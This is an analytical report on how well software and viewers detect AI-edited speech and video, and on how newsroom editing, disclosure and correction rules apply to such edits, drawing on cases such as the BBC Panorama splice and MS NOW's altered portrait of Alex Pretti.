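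Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, report this effect in their own company's product. ARCAS caught 99.60% of 4.8 million clips that were synthetic from end to end. On sentences with one replaced word, its success depended on how much of the clip the word took up:

| Altered share of the clip | Clips caught |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | 2.4% |
| 10% to 25% | 24.6% |
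| 25% to 50% | 62.6% |
| 50% or more | 92.8% |

Those test sentences last only a few seconds, so one word makes up a fair share of each. In a one-minute interview clip, one word would fall far below the 10% line. Lowering the alarm threshold would not help much, because the detector gave most of the missed clips scores close to zero.

Judging each stretch separately avoids the averaging, but it creates more opportunities for error. If a program wrongly flags 1% of genuine half-second stretches, and its errors are independent, an unedited 30-second clip has a 45% chance of at least one false flag.

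A detector's accuracy also depends on its training data. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, detectors trained only on wholly generated speech do much worse on partly edited speech, while those trained on recordings containing short fakes work on both. Older collections of partial fakes consist of real sentences with synthetic pieces spliced in, and detectors trained on them tend to rely on the joins. Infilling leaves much less of a join to find.

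In *PartialEdit*, Zhang and colleagues measured the drop in detector performance with the equal error rate. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of genuine files it wrongly flags. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50%. They trained the same detector on three sets of material, and each column below shows its error rate on one kind of test file.

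| Training material | Spliced synthetic pieces | One word generated from context, pasted into the original | One word generated from context, whole file rebuilt by a codec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spliced pieces | 2.55% | 23.72% | 12.95% |
| Words generated from context | 23.06% | 2.14% | 0.41% |
| Both | 3.00% | 2.61% | 0.64% |

A detector trained on the one-word edits gets about 2% wrong. It does worse on edits made with a method it wasn't trained on, and this holds when the training and test methods are swapped.

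Huang and colleagues found the same pattern with a different editing tool. Their best detector, trained on pasted words, classified 99.55% of files correctly when the edited ones contained pasted words and 86.83% when the words had been generated to fit. Accuracy fell to 69.58% when the genuine clips had also been through the software that turns the model's output into sound, so that traces of that software no longer separated real from edited. Half the files were genuine, so guessing would have scored 50%. The detector's score for locating the edit fell further across the same three tests, from 97 to 52 to 40 on a 100-point scale that penalises both misses and false alarms. Training on clips that had all passed through the same software largely fixed the problem, but the detector still struggled with edits made by VoiceCraft, a tool it had not been trained on.

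A newsroom rarely knows which tool somebody used to edit a recording, so it needs to know how well detection software works on tools the software wasn't trained on. In the *PartialEdit* experiments, a program trained to locate edits made with Audiobox-Speech had an error rate of 0.11% on that tool and 22.35% on another tool, VoiceCraft.

Detection programs can also mistake codec traces in unedited speech for signs of an edit. Zhang and colleagues trained a program without any genuine speech that had been rebuilt by a codec, and it could not find the edited word in a rebuilt file, with an error rate of 47%. When they included such speech in the training as genuine, the rate fell to about 5%. Selvarajan and colleagues conclude that ARCAS responds to codec traces across the file rather than to the edit itself. A detector might therefore flag an interview as edited when the publisher had only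 used a codec-based tool to clean up the sound.

These tests don't cover some kinds of edits. *PartialEdit* tests locating only replaced words, and says that finding deletions, such as the cut "not" in the mayor's sentence, needs a different method. The survey also reports little research on changes of tone, so a calm sentence made to sound angry might also go undetected.

Reposting can make fake videos harder to detect. Liu and colleagues simulated sharing between apps by repeatedly compressing videos with settings measured on services such as TikTok and WhatsApp. Before compression, a detector called WaveRep had a 93% chance of rating a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip. Within five rounds, that fell to close to 50%, no better than guessing. Ordinary camera faults also led to genuine videos being flagged as fake. Another detector, D3, had a false-alarm rate 39 percentage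 points higher on genuine videos in which the camera kept refocusing or the picture was grainy than on other genuine footage.

### Matched twins in AV-FABLE

A test collection can accidentally make a detector look better than it is. If all the edited files have a different frame rate from the genuine ones, a program can score well by checking the frame rate. *AV-FABLE* (Huang, Au and colleagues, October 2026) tried to prevent such shortcuts by pairing every edited video with an unedited counterpart.

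The researchers started from existing collections of videos of everyday activities, kitchen work and people talking. Software listed the events in each video, such as a spoken sentence, a sound or an action. An AI model chose one event and planned a change to the sound, the picture or both, and a second model checked that an editing tool could carry out the plan. The tool received the chosen stretch with a few seconds on either side, and the researchers put its output back at the same point. The unedited version went through the same cropping, reinsertion and export. Two people compared every edit with the unedited version, and a third settled the 7.7% of cases where they disagreed. A classifier that saw only technical file data did little better than guessing, so processing both versions the same way seems to have worked, although the editing tools may still leave traces inside the altered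 stretch.

The collection holds 16,650 pairs, nearly 1,000 hours of material, with 10,306 audio edits and 11,847 visual edits made with 27 combinations of tool and method. Half the altered videos have less than 9.45% of their length changed. The typical edit lasts about nine seconds, much longer than a single replaced word, so a system that does well on this collection could still miss a one-word edit like the mayor's "not".

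Three general-purpose AI models that take in both sound and pictures did little better than guessing when asked directly to detect edits. They scored between 50 and 52 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, and almost never located an edit. But simple classifiers could tell altered stretches from genuine ones using the models' internal signals, scoring about 91 for sound and 81 for pictures.

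Huang and colleagues built their own system on those internal signals, with one part for sound and another for pictures, and tested it on material unlike its training data. The location score in the table runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system marks the right stretch on the right track, sound or picture.

| Test material | Detection | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training videos | 96.0 | 91.3 |
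| Videos from other sources | 89.9 | 70.2 |
| Unfamiliar editing tools | 79.4 | 49.1 |
| An unfamiliar method of generating video from text and a picture | 84.6 | 68.1 |

The team that built the test also built the best-scoring system, but it reported where that system failed. When recordings were edited with tools new to the system, it was still useful for detecting that an edit had been made, but much less reliable at locating it. On familiar material, it wrongly flagged 3.52% of the unedited counterparts.

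### How much a flag proves

Even with a low false-alarm rate, such as 3.52%, most flags can be false when nearly all the clips are genuine. Suppose a newsroom screens 10,000 clips, 50 of them altered, using a detector that correctly classifies 98% of altered clips and 98% of genuine ones. It catches 49 of the altered clips but also flags 199 of the 9,950 genuine ones, so about 80% of its 248 flags are false.

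Written as a formula, the share of flags that are correct is

p × h ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of clips that are altered, h the share of altered clips the detector catches and f the share of genuine clips it wrongly flags. In the example, p is 0.005, h is 0.98 and f is 0.02, which gives 0.198. For at least half the flags to be correct, f would have to fall below about 0.5%.

The problem is worse at measured error rates, some of which the table applies to the same 10,000 clips. The WaveRep row uses the best result that Liu and colleagues obtained from 18 video detectors when they allowed each to flag 1% of real clips. The ARCAS row uses its results on real and fake speech from social media, where it caught 78.8% of fakes and flagged 4.3% of real clips. The viewers are the *FakeParts* participants who looked for removed objects.

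| Who or what is checking | Altered clips caught, of 50 | Genuine clips flagged, of 9,950 | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary detector, 98% right | 49 | 199 | 80% |
| WaveRep | 7 | 100 | 93% |
| ARCAS | 39 | 424 | 91% |
| Viewers | 29 | 2,408 | 99% |

False-alarm rates vary widely with the material. In one test, ARCAS flagged none of 10,573 genuine audiobook sentences. A flag on a recording of that kind would be strong evidence of an edit, though the same detector caught only 4% of edits that took up less than a tenth of the clip. In another test, it flagged 22.3% of genuine Polish speech. A newsroom therefore needs the false-alarm rate for recordings like its own, in the same language and with the same compression, which a headline accuracy figure does not provide.

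The other way to make a flag more reliable is for reporters to check only clips that already look suspicious. If a quarter of those clips are altered, the imaginary detector would be right about 94% of its flags. So a flag on a clip that came from an anonymous account and shows a politician saying something out of character deserves more weight than a flag from routine screening.

A detector's flag is a good reason to look for the original recording, but it isn't enough by itself to report that a clip is fake. An editor should ask what has happened to the file since it was recorded, because noise removal and a platform's own processing can leave traces throughout the file that detectors react to. Where possible, the editor can run a genuine recording from the same source through the same steps and see whether the detector flags that too. A detector that marks the suspect seconds is more useful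 than one that only scores the whole file, because a reporter can check those seconds against a second camera, a full transcript or the speaker's own account.

A clean result is even weaker evidence. If WaveRep checked the 10,000 clips, 43 of the 50 altered ones would be among the 9,893 it didn't flag. The chance that a clip is altered would fall only from 0.50% before the check to 0.43% after a clean result. If the mayor's clip comes back clean, a reporter would learn more by asking for the full recording or phoning the clinic.

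## Do the rules for news pictures and broadcast editing carry over?

Viewers and software miss too many edits to enforce a disclosure rule by detection, so disclosure depends largely on what editors consider their duty. News organisations had written rules on editing long before generative AI, but the rules for pictures and speech differ. News photographers may not add or remove anything within the frame, and disclosing the change in a caption does not usually excuse it. Broadcasters may cut parts of a recorded answer without telling the audience if the speaker's meaning survives. An AI edit to a filmed interview can change the picture and the speech at once, and the two rules often conflict over whether such an edit is acceptable.

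### What photographers may change

The National Press Photographers Association (NPPA), an American professional body, declared in its 1990 statement of principle that it is wrong to alter a photograph's content "in any way that deceives the public" (iMediaEthics, *NPPA has specific ethics code for digital photography*). Its code of ethics extends this duty to sound, and members must not "add or alter sound in any way that can mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects" (iMediaEthics, *NPPA Ethics Code leads the way in the Photoshop jungle*).

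That wording doesn't specify any software, so it covers AI tools as well as darkroom edits. In January 2026, the association used its rule on altered content to condemn the White House's version of the Nekima Levy Armstrong arrest photograph, which was altered to show her crying. PetaPixel's *NPPA ‘Emphatically Opposes’ White House’s Manipulation of Journalistic Images* (2026) quotes the association's view that altering editorial content to misrepresent people or events is "incompatible with professional practice". Because the rule depends on whether an alteration deceives, a photographer who openly announced one might not break it.

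Other organisations list the operations they allow, which leaves much less room for argument. *Telling the Story*, the published standards of the American news agency Associated Press, lets photographers crop a picture, lighten or darken parts of it, make normal colour adjustments and remove marks left by dust on the sensor. They may do only the minimum needed to reproduce the scene accurately. They may not blur a background or even correct red eye, although the correction would deceive no one because viewers know that the person's eyes were not really red.

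Barrett's *Standards around generative AI* bases the Associated Press's 2023 AI rule directly on the agency's older rule against altering any elements of its photos, video or audio. Staff therefore may not use generative AI to add or subtract any elements. The guidance also tells journalists to treat anything a generative tool produces as unvetted source material, and to leave out any material whose authenticity they doubt.

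The news agency Reuters has an equally short rule for pictures, "no additions or deletions". The version reproduced by Fotoferia also forbids changing tone or colour to disguise part of an image, and anyone who materially alters a picture faces dismissal. Reuters issued more detailed limits on particular editing tools in January 2007, after it had distributed two doctored photographs of the war between Israel and Hezbollah, according to Reviewed's *Reuters Issues New Photoshop Rules for Photographers* (2007). Reuters's 2023 AI framework deals mainly with responsibility. Reporters and editors must approve and answer for any content that relies on AI, according to The Baron (2023), a website about the agency.

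World Press Photo, which runs an annual contest for photojournalists, has the most detailed AI rules. Entrants may not add, rearrange, reverse, distort or remove people or objects. *What counts as manipulation*, which covers the 2026 contest, also disqualifies any entry made with generative fill, a tool that paints new content into a chosen area. Entrants may use AI-powered enhancement only if it does not significantly change the image, introduce new information or remove information that the camera captured. The organisers and the jury decide how much noise reduction is acceptable. The contest does not allow Adobe Super Resolution or Topaz Photo AI, because they use generative models that invent detail as they enlarge and sharpen images.

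World Press Photo can check compliance because it has required photographers whose work reaches the second-to-last round to submit their original camera files since 2014, according to its *Why manipulation matters*. The rule against adding or subtracting content has wide support in the profession. Every respondent to *The Integrity of the Image*, a survey of news organisations in several countries, considered such changes unacceptable in news and documentary pictures. However, organisations with looser practices had less reason to reply.

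Brian Walski, a staff photographer for the *Los Angeles Times*, lost his job under a rule of this kind in 2003. While covering the invasion of Iraq, he photographed a British soldier directing civilians near Basra and combined two frames, taken moments apart, into one stronger composition. The newspaper ran it on the front page. Staff at the *Hartford Courant*, which also used the picture, noticed that some of the civilians in the background appeared twice. Walski admitted combining the frames, and the *Times* dismissed him within days.

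Everything in Walski's composite had been in front of his camera, so a defender could say that readers learned nothing false about the war. A critic could answer that the gesture and the crowd never occurred together as shown. The newspaper did not need to settle this, because its policy forbade any alteration of a news photograph's content.

### What broadcasters may cut

Broadcasters cannot run every interview in full, so their rules assume that editors will cut. Channel 4, the British broadcaster, tells programme-makers not to edit a contribution so that it misrepresents what the person said or did, "including by omission". McGuire, who worked as a reporter and producer for Canada's CBC Radio, gives students the same rule in *Ethical guidelines for editing audio*, calling never changing the interviewee's meaning the most important rule of all. Both rules concern the result of the cut,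 and an editor can follow them without telling the audience about it.

The Associated Press is stricter. It forbids cuts within a newsmaker's audio soundbite, although a manager may approve shortening an overly long pause. Video editors may shorten an answer and cover the join with a cutaway, a shot of something else, as long as they preserve the meaning. Editors may also remove a stumble by one of the agency's own correspondents. Treating newsmakers and correspondents differently makes sense if the purpose is to protect evidence, because the audience relies on a newsmaker's recording to show how that person spoke.

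Radio producers have long disagreed about smaller cuts, such as removing an "uh". The Online News Association's *Audio*, a guide written mainly by Thomas Kent, describes two camps. One drops the "uh", as a newspaper would, because the aim is to convey fairly what the speaker said. The other holds that listeners expect to hear the words exactly as they were spoken, so the only honest choices are to play the full clip or disclose the edit.

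Kent is more worried about joining soundbites from different parts of a speech. A newspaper can mark a gap with an ellipsis, but sound has no equivalent, so listeners may believe the speaker said the sentences in that order. Kent suggests separating the passages with a fade or a line of commentary, or explaining the edit in the credits.

Adding sound is much harder to justify than cutting it. RTDNA's *Video & Audio Editing*, guidance from an American association of broadcast journalists, warns editors against adding sound from another place or time if it might mislead the audience, or moving a sound from one scene to another. It suggests that editors imagine what the audience would say if it knew how they had put the story together. The Associated Press bans "cheating" sound to embellish an event, and requires staff to consult a senior editor before adding even neutral background noise to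 cover a technical fault.

### A plain cut that failed

The BBC's *Panorama* programme broke the meaning rule with conventional editing. A week before the 2024 US presidential election, it showed a 12-second clip of Donald Trump's speech of 6 January 2021, given shortly before a crowd stormed the Capitol. According to Inquisitr's *Judge lets Trump's $10 billion defamation claim against BBC proceed* (2026), the clip joined remarks that Trump had made nearly 55 minutes apart. He seemed to tell supporters to walk to the Capitol and "fight like hell" in one continuous statement. Trump's lawyers say the programme also left out a passage in which he called for peaceful protest.

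The edit became a scandal a year later, when the *Daily Telegraph* published parts of a dossier by Michael Prescott, a former BBC adviser on editorial standards (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The *Telegraph* then revealed a similar edit in a 2022 edition of *Newsnight*, according to Gulf Daily News' *BBC apologises to Trump*. The BBC's director-general and head of news both resigned.

In its apology, quoted in Axios' *BBC formally apologizes to President Trump for documentary edit* (2025), the BBC admitted that the edit had suggested viewers were seeing "a single continuous section of the speech" and so had given the impression of a direct call for violence. That is the danger Kent describes. Trump had spoken every word in the clip, so a transcript of it would have looked accurate. A visible break between the two passages might have warned viewers of the cut, but it would not have restored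 the missing call for peace.

Trump sued the BBC for $10 billion in a federal court in Florida. The BBC described the clip as ordinary condensing of a 70-minute speech. Sanders (2026) reported in *Trump granted delay in $10 billion BBC lawsuit deposition* that Judge Jeffrey Kuntz refused to dismiss the defamation claim on 10 November 2026, calling the edit "not trimming around the edges but creating something different". At this stage Kuntz had to decide only whether Trump's case was plausible. The BBC denies that it acted with malice, harmed Trump's reputation or is answerable to a Florida court. Reed (2026) reported in *Judge rebukes Trump lawyers for deposition caveat in BBC lawsuit* on 2 December that Trump must give sworn evidence by 22 January if the case is to continue. Kuntz has set the trial for 3 May 2027.

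Trump has also told reporters that the BBC used AI to put words in his mouth, which Sanders describes as false. Even if Trump had been right, it would have made little difference to viewers in 2024. They believed he had given one continuous instruction, and a cloned voice could have left them with the same belief.

A broadcaster can also disclose its cuts by publishing what it left out. In October 2024 the American network CBS aired different parts of Kamala Harris's answer to one question on two programmes, and Trump, then her opponent for the presidency, accused it of deceptive editing and sued. CBS released the full transcript and the unedited footage in February 2025. Its parent company, Paramount, settled the lawsuit that July and agreed that the programme *60 Minutes* would publish transcripts of future interviews with presidential candidates. Two months later, after Kristi Noem complained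 about cuts to her interview on *Face the Nation*, CBS decided to show that programme's interviews live or unedited.

A transcript would have exposed the *Panorama* splice, because anyone could have seen how far apart the two passages were. It would not expose a change of tone, and a typist who tidied the text might leave out the mayor's "um" as well. The unedited recording shows both and gives people outside the newsroom a copy to compare with the broadcast. Few viewers will watch it, but in most of the known cases one person with another copy was enough to expose the edit. Live interviews avoid hidden cuts, but they broadcast a guest's false or defamatory claims before anyone can check them.

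### The argument for one duty

Journalists argued for applying old rules to new tools well before generative AI. In a 1990 memo introducing digital processing at the Associated Press, later reprinted by Nieman Reports, photo desk head Vincent Alabiso wrote that the answers to the ethical questions "all come from old values". A writer for Poynter (2002), an American journalism school, argued that the NPPA's rule for photographs also covers video and added sound.

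The argument for applying the same rules to AI is that audiences take a recording of a real person as evidence of what that person said and did. An editor who makes a material change without telling them uses that trust to make them believe something that the camera and microphone did not record. The harm comes from the false belief, whether the editor cut tape or used AI, so on this argument editors owe audiences the same duty whatever the tool.

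The assumption that audiences treat recordings as evidence is broadly right for news. Kent observes that people generally expect audio to be what somebody really said. The assumption is weaker for trailers, comedy and reality television, where audiences expect some contrivance. It may also be weakening for news. Listeners in Müller and Choong's game mistook more genuine speech for fake than players of an earlier version had. If people stopped believing recordings, an undisclosed edit could no longer exploit their belief. But an editor could hardly use that as a defence, because newsrooms publish interview clips so that people will believe them.

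The claim about exploiting trust supports a narrower rule than the photographers', because it applies only to material changes and so doesn't rule out the red-eye correction. The photographers' stricter rule needs its own justification, and there are at least two. Editors under pressure are poor judges of whether their own changes matter, but a colleague with the original file can quickly see whether anyone added or removed something. Later users may also need details that nobody thought important at the time. The NPPA's 1990 statement mentions preserving pictures as a historical record, and a forensic examiner may similarly need the hum behind the mayor's voice.

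Professional bodies have deliberately kept specific tools out of their rules. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, revised its code in 2026 for the first time in 12 years, partly because of AI. The new line, quoted in Pew Research Center's *The Briefing*, reads "speed, technology or medium do not excuse inaccuracy or unfairness". Columbia Journalism Review reported that the drafting committee avoided the term "AI" so that the code would not become outdated.

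The duty should not depend on which tool is used, but editors still need a way to tell when an edit breaches it. Most codes do this by listing operations, such as cropping, equalising or adding an object. Those lists worked because each operation had a fairly predictable effect on what the audience saw or heard. The effect is much harder to predict from the name of the operation when an editor uses generative tools.

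### Where AI editing strains the rules

The Associated Press permits noise reduction as long as it does not alter the content of the audio. A codec-based tool may keep every word while rebuilding the whole file, so whether it meets that condition depends on whether "content" means the words or the recorded sound. Applying World Press Photo's ban on "new information" literally to sound would rule out every such clean-up, including harmless ones. But ignoring the rebuilding because the result sounds the same would let the tool's mistakes go uncaught.

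World Press Photo's procedure suggests a way round this. The organisers automatically exclude an entry if the photographer added or removed an object, but send doubtful changes of colour and contrast to the jury. Similarly, a radio desk could ban generated words, treat a codec's reconstruction of speech as an adjustment, and have somebody check the words and the voice against the original before broadcast. Without the original, the desk cannot do this check and should leave the noise in.

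Editors who check only the transcript can miss changes in tone that break the meaning rule. Broadcasters already know that how footage is presented affects its meaning, even when every word and object stays in place, as in slow motion. RTDNA cites research by Brooke Barnette and Maria Elizabeth Grabe in which viewers rated people accused of a murder as guiltier when the footage ran in slow motion. Viewers also held a weeping mother more responsible for her children's deaths in a fire when they saw her in slow motion.

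The existing codes are better worded than the transcript test. Channel 4's rule covers what a contributor "said or did", and the NPPA forbids misrepresenting subjects. Associated Press tells its writers that a source's smile or gesture can matter as much as the quotation. So the codes need no new principle for edit E, which makes the mayor's calm voice sound angry, but editors need to apply the existing one to the sound of the voice as well as the words.

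Enhancement creates a different risk, because it resembles an adjustment that the codes allow. Whoever sharpened the blurred frame of Alex Pretti's last moments may have seen it as no more than brightening a dark picture, but the software invented a scene. The picture codes, as written, handle this well. Associated Press allows only adjustments that restore a photograph's authentic nature, and software cannot restore detail that the camera never captured. World Press Photo bans the enlarging tools by name. The danger is that staff may not know which of their tools calculate from the recorded picture and which generate new detail. A list of product names helps them today but will go out of date with the next software update.

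All these rules apply to people who decide to make an edit. When YouTube altered Shorts after upload, a creator could have followed every code on this subject and still published an altered clip. World Press Photo closes part of this gap by restricting camera settings. Photographer Glyn Dewis' blog post *Focus Stacking, AI and What Counts as a Photograph* reports that the 2026 contest accepts phone pictures only if they were taken in standard mode, which excludes portrait mode and HDR (merging several exposures). Dewis notes that this shuts out "a fair bit of ordinary, honest photography".

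A contest can reject honest work without serious harm, but a newsroom can't do the same with the only footage of a shooting. Newsrooms also can't control what platforms do to their uploads. It is fair, though, to expect them to check their clips on the platforms where they publish them and to keep an unprocessed copy on their own sites. It would be unfair to blame an editor for a change that a platform made secretly, but that excuse no longer applies once the editor learns of the change.

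Finally, a code binds only people who accept it. The *Los Angeles Times* could dismiss Walski because it employed him, and World Press Photo can exclude an entry from its own contest. But the NPPA could only condemn the White House, and no professional body has authority over an anonymous account that sells probiotics using a professor's face. Even professional editors work under different expectations in entertainment. *The Frankenbite* (Becker, 2017) examines how producers of factual television rearrange picture and sound to create new meaning. Its title comes from the trade's word for speech assembled from fragments, a technique the *Panorama* clip used in a current affairs programme.

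This objection applies more to enforcement than to the duty itself. The argument from trust is based on what viewers believe, and viewers believed the White House's photograph whether or not its press staff had signed a code. That argument gives reasons to call the picture wrong, but it doesn't settle who could make the White House take it down.

### The mayor's sentence under both rules

In the earlier example, a mayor says on camera, "We did not close the clinic, um, because of cost." The table applies two rules to the six edits. The *picture rule* is the photographers' ban on adding, removing or rearranging content, extended to sound. The *meaning rule* is the broadcasters' test of whether an edit preserves the speaker's meaning.

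| Edit | Picture rule | Meaning rule |
|---|---|---|
| A. Remove a background hum | Allows it if the tool only filters; forbids it if the tool generates new speech | Allows it if the words and voice still match the original |
| B. Cut the "um" and its pause | Forbids it | Usually allows it, but doubtful here because the pause affects the meaning |
| C. Generate frames to hide that cut | Forbids it | Allows it if judged alone |
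| D. Resynthesise a mispronounced "clinic" | Forbids it | Allows it in a story about the clinic; forbids it in one about the mayor's health |
| E. Make the voice sound angry | Forbids it | Allows it if only words count; forbids it if manner counts |
| F. Delete "not" | Forbids it | Forbids it |

The rules give the same answer for edit F and, if the tool only filters, for edit A. On edit B, most radio producers would follow the meaning rule and Associated Press the picture rule. The mayor's sentence is a reason to prefer the agency's rule. A producer who cuts an "um" is normally right that nothing has changed, but only one unusually alert to grammar would notice that this pause helps to show whether the clinic stayed open. Under the agency's rule, though, listeners hear many harmless hesitations.

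How an editor judges Edit C depends heavily on whether they judge cuts separately. Associated Press lets an editor hide a join behind a cutaway, so hiding a join cannot be wrong in itself. But a cutaway uses footage that a camera recorded, and many viewers know that one may cover a cut. Generated frames make the mayor appear to speak without interruption. A broadcaster should find it hard to call that cosmetic, since the BBC had to apologise when *Panorama* made separate passages look continuous. Edits B and C together do the same on a small scale.

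For edit D, the picture rule looks harsh in a report about the clinic, but the newsroom can easily leave the sound alone and put the word in a subtitle. Associated Press similarly tells writers to paraphrase a flawed quotation accurately instead of correcting it. Few people would say the subtitle alters the recording, and it leaves the evidence intact for anyone asking about the mayor's speech.

The picture rule bars editors from generating material, which covers C, D and E, and it doesn't require them to judge what the material means. The meaning rule is better suited to cuts, which newsrooms have to make, and it is enough to rule out F. A newsroom could sensibly apply the picture rule to whatever a tool generates and the meaning rule to whatever an editor removes. Only B would then be hard to decide.

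This combination would still be too strict for a podcast whose guest wants a garbled word fixed. The picture rule forbids the repair even if the podcaster discloses it, while the meaning rule allows it without disclosure. Neither of these older rules provides for what seems the most natural solution, which is to make the repair and disclose it.

### The case for cleaning up without a label

Many editors would object that nobody needs to be told about routine clean-up. Newspapers have always dropped the "uh" from quotations, and readers do not feel cheated. Almost every broadcast recording is adjusted for volume and tone, so labelling them all would not help listeners tell one from another. Clean sound also helps the speaker, whom an audience may judge unfairly for a bad telephone line. The BBC told the EBU (2025), the association of European public broadcasters, that it labels AI wherever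 there is "any risk that the audience might be materially misled". Removing a hum would not normally require a label under that standard.

Much of this is persuasive, but clean-up can change more than sound quality. Kent gives the example of an editor who makes a voice from a static-filled phone line crystal clear. The words are unchanged, but listeners may now think the speaker came to the studio. Noise can indicate where someone was, and in a report from a war zone that might be the most important thing in the clip.

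The comparison with newspapers also works less well for generative tools. A reporter who drops an "uh" knows exactly what is missing, but an editor who uses a generative cleaner may not know which words it has changed. The defence depends on the editor having judged the change immaterial, which the editor can't do without comparing the output with the original.

RTDNA suggests that editors ask how willing they would be to explain the process to a newspaper reporter writing a front-page story about it. An editor who had turned down a hum would have no difficulty, but one who had resynthesised the mayor's voice to make it clearer would probably wish the clip had carried a caption. It is therefore defensible to leave out a notice for filtering that somebody has checked against the original. A clip in which software generated the speech needs a notice even if every word is right, because listeners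 will assume the voice is the mayor's own.

The BBC's wording is stricter in places. Its updated guidance, quoted by IBC, a broadcasting trade publication, requires that "any use of AI" in creating, presenting or distributing content be transparent and clear to the audience. Taken literally, that would cover a noise filter that uses machine learning. The BBC's labelling policy is easier to follow, but its weakness is that the people who made the edit also decide whether it could mislead. A programme could meet both standards by keeping a list on its website of the tools it routinely uses and saving on-air labels for changes to what a person says or how they appear.

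### Alterations the audience knows about

News codes allow some departures from a plain record of events if the audience knows about them. World Press Photo accepts deliberate re-enactments that serve a clear purpose, and posed portraits, if the photographer explains them in the caption. The Associated Press accepts composite pictures as graphics if nobody could mistake them for photographs.

Documentary makers rely on disclosure more heavily. The Archival Producers Alliance, a group of researchers who find old footage for films, published guidelines on generative AI in 2024. The guidelines don't ban synthetic material, but they encourage film-makers to use authentic material wherever they can, to keep a record of every generated element, and to tell the audience when AI has created or altered what looks like a historical source. *Roadrunner* would have failed them because Morgan Neville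 meant the synthetic Bourdain lines to pass unnoticed. Disclosing the lines on screen would have met the duty of transparency, but it wouldn't necessarily have answered the separate objection that Bourdain never agreed to them.

Hiding a source's identity is the strongest case for a disclosed material edit. The BBC told IBC that it will label AI face-swaps that anonymise contributors. A swapped face changes what the recording shows, so the picture rule would forbid it. But the label can tell viewers that the face is not the contributor's without revealing who the contributor is.

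CBC News, the Canadian public broadcaster, considered the same technique and rejected it. It described the decision in a case study, *How CBC News decided against using AI* (2024), for Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on synthetic media. There is a good argument for that caution. Viewers can't see the expressions on a blurred or darkened face, so they know they are judging only the words and the voice. A generated face has expressions, and viewers may use them to judge whether the source is sincere, even when the face is labelled as not real. If the software softens a grimace or adds a hint of a smile, it has made something like edit E to a witness. A newsroom that chooses a face-swap should compare the expressions with the original footage before broadcast, and mention in the label that software produced the expressions too.

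## Does corrections practice work for altered recordings?

The rules on pictures and interviews tell editors what to avoid before they publish, and newsrooms use corrections for mistakes that get through. A correction tells the audience what was wrong and what has replaced it, which is most of what they would want to know about an altered recording. But corrections work best for text on a publisher's own page, and people copy, clip and replay recordings elsewhere.

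### What a good correction does

PBS, the American public television network, requires producers to correct errors "in a timely manner that is abundantly clear to the audience". Its memo *Be Transparent About Corrections* says a notice should briefly explain the error and then give the right information. For a video, the notice must at least appear on the pages that carry it, as close to the video as possible. If a station will show the programme again, the producers must fix the error in the programme and acknowledge it in the credits. The memo also warns staff not to delete a false social media post as if it had never existed, and generally recommends posting a screenshot of it. A good correction therefore states what was wrong and what replaced it, appears where the error appeared, and leaves a record.

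Under rules reproduced by NewsLab, a training resource for journalists, broadcasters should correct an error in the equivalent bulletin, because the people watching at 5 a.m. are probably not those who watched at 11 p.m.

The Associated Press's policy, as Poynter (2018) quotes it, is that "a correction must always be labeled a correction", and the agency does not allow softer words such as "fixes" or "clarifies" for factual errors. PBS allows the heading "editor's note" for an oversight that is not a factual error, such as missing context, but not as a euphemism for a correction.

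A *stealth edit* is a change to published material made without a correction notice. People who read the first version never learn that it was wrong, and anyone who quoted it seems to have invented the quotation. The Online News Association notes that critics faulted *The New York Times* for changing a prominent breaking story without telling readers at the time. Margaret Sullivan, then the newspaper's public editor, argued that audiences deserve to know when a story has changed substantially. Newsrooms do tolerate silent fixes to trivial errors. PBS, for example, lets staff delete a post with a typo or a broken link and publish a corrected one without explanation.

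Disclosure is due when an altered recording is published, because the editor already knows about the edit. A correction is due only when somebody finds an error, which may be hours or years later. If a publisher knowingly runs a material edit without disclosing it, a later notice repairs only part of the damage. A publisher that unknowingly runs somebody else's altered file can't disclose the edit. It can check the file before publication, as PBS's *Accuracy* asks producers to do with third-party pictures, but afterwards it can only issue a correction. A correction also depends on the publisher accepting that there was an error, which the White House never did over its altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong.

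### The portrait on MS NOW

On 26 January 2026, two days after federal agents killed the nurse Alex Pretti, the cable channel MS NOW showed an AI-altered portrait of him on Nicolle Wallace's programme *Deadline: White House*. The original was an official portrait from the Department of Veterans Affairs, where Pretti worked. A poor-quality photograph of it was circulating, and somebody, probably an internet user, had put that copy through a generative AI model to make it clearer. According to PetaPixel, the altered version had broader shoulders, more tanned skin, a less pronounced nose and garbled lettering on the shirt.

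Soon after the broadcast, viewers pointed out that the picture looked different from one that Pretti's trade union had provided. MS NOW then replaced the video's YouTube thumbnail and added an editor's note there explaining the change: "The previous thumbnail used was an AI-enhanced image of Alex Pretti." The network acted quickly, and by Tuesday an article on the commentator Megyn Kelly's website, *MS NOW Forced to Take Down 'AI-Enhanced' Image of Alex Pretti* (2026), was discussing the removal.

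The admission was weaker than the agencies' policies would require. MS NOW headed it "editor's note", and "AI-enhanced" sounds like an improvement. Viewers expect a portrait in a news report to show what the person looked like. This one was inaccurate, which is a reason for a correction even if the portrait had no bearing on how Pretti died.

The note also did not mention the changes to Pretti's face and body, or that the network had found the picture online. Two days after the broadcast, the podcaster Joe Rogan told his audience that the network had made Pretti handsome so that people would feel more sympathy. TheWrap's *Joe Rogan Mocks AI-Altered Alex Pretti Image Accidentally Aired by MS NOW* reported that Rogan was wrong to assume the network had altered the picture. MS NOW told the fact-checking site Snopes that it had not known about the alteration. One more sentence of explanation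 in the note might have prevented the accusation.

The biggest problem was where the note appeared. According to Snopes, the picture had run on television, on the network's website and on YouTube. Fox News reported that MS NOW had also re-edited the segment on YouTube, but the note mentioned only the thumbnail, so its readers would not learn that the altered picture had been part of the programme. Fox News, TheWrap and PetaPixel covered the affair, and none of them reported a correction on air. If there was none, the only viewers of the original broadcast whom MS NOW told were those who later opened the YouTube page.

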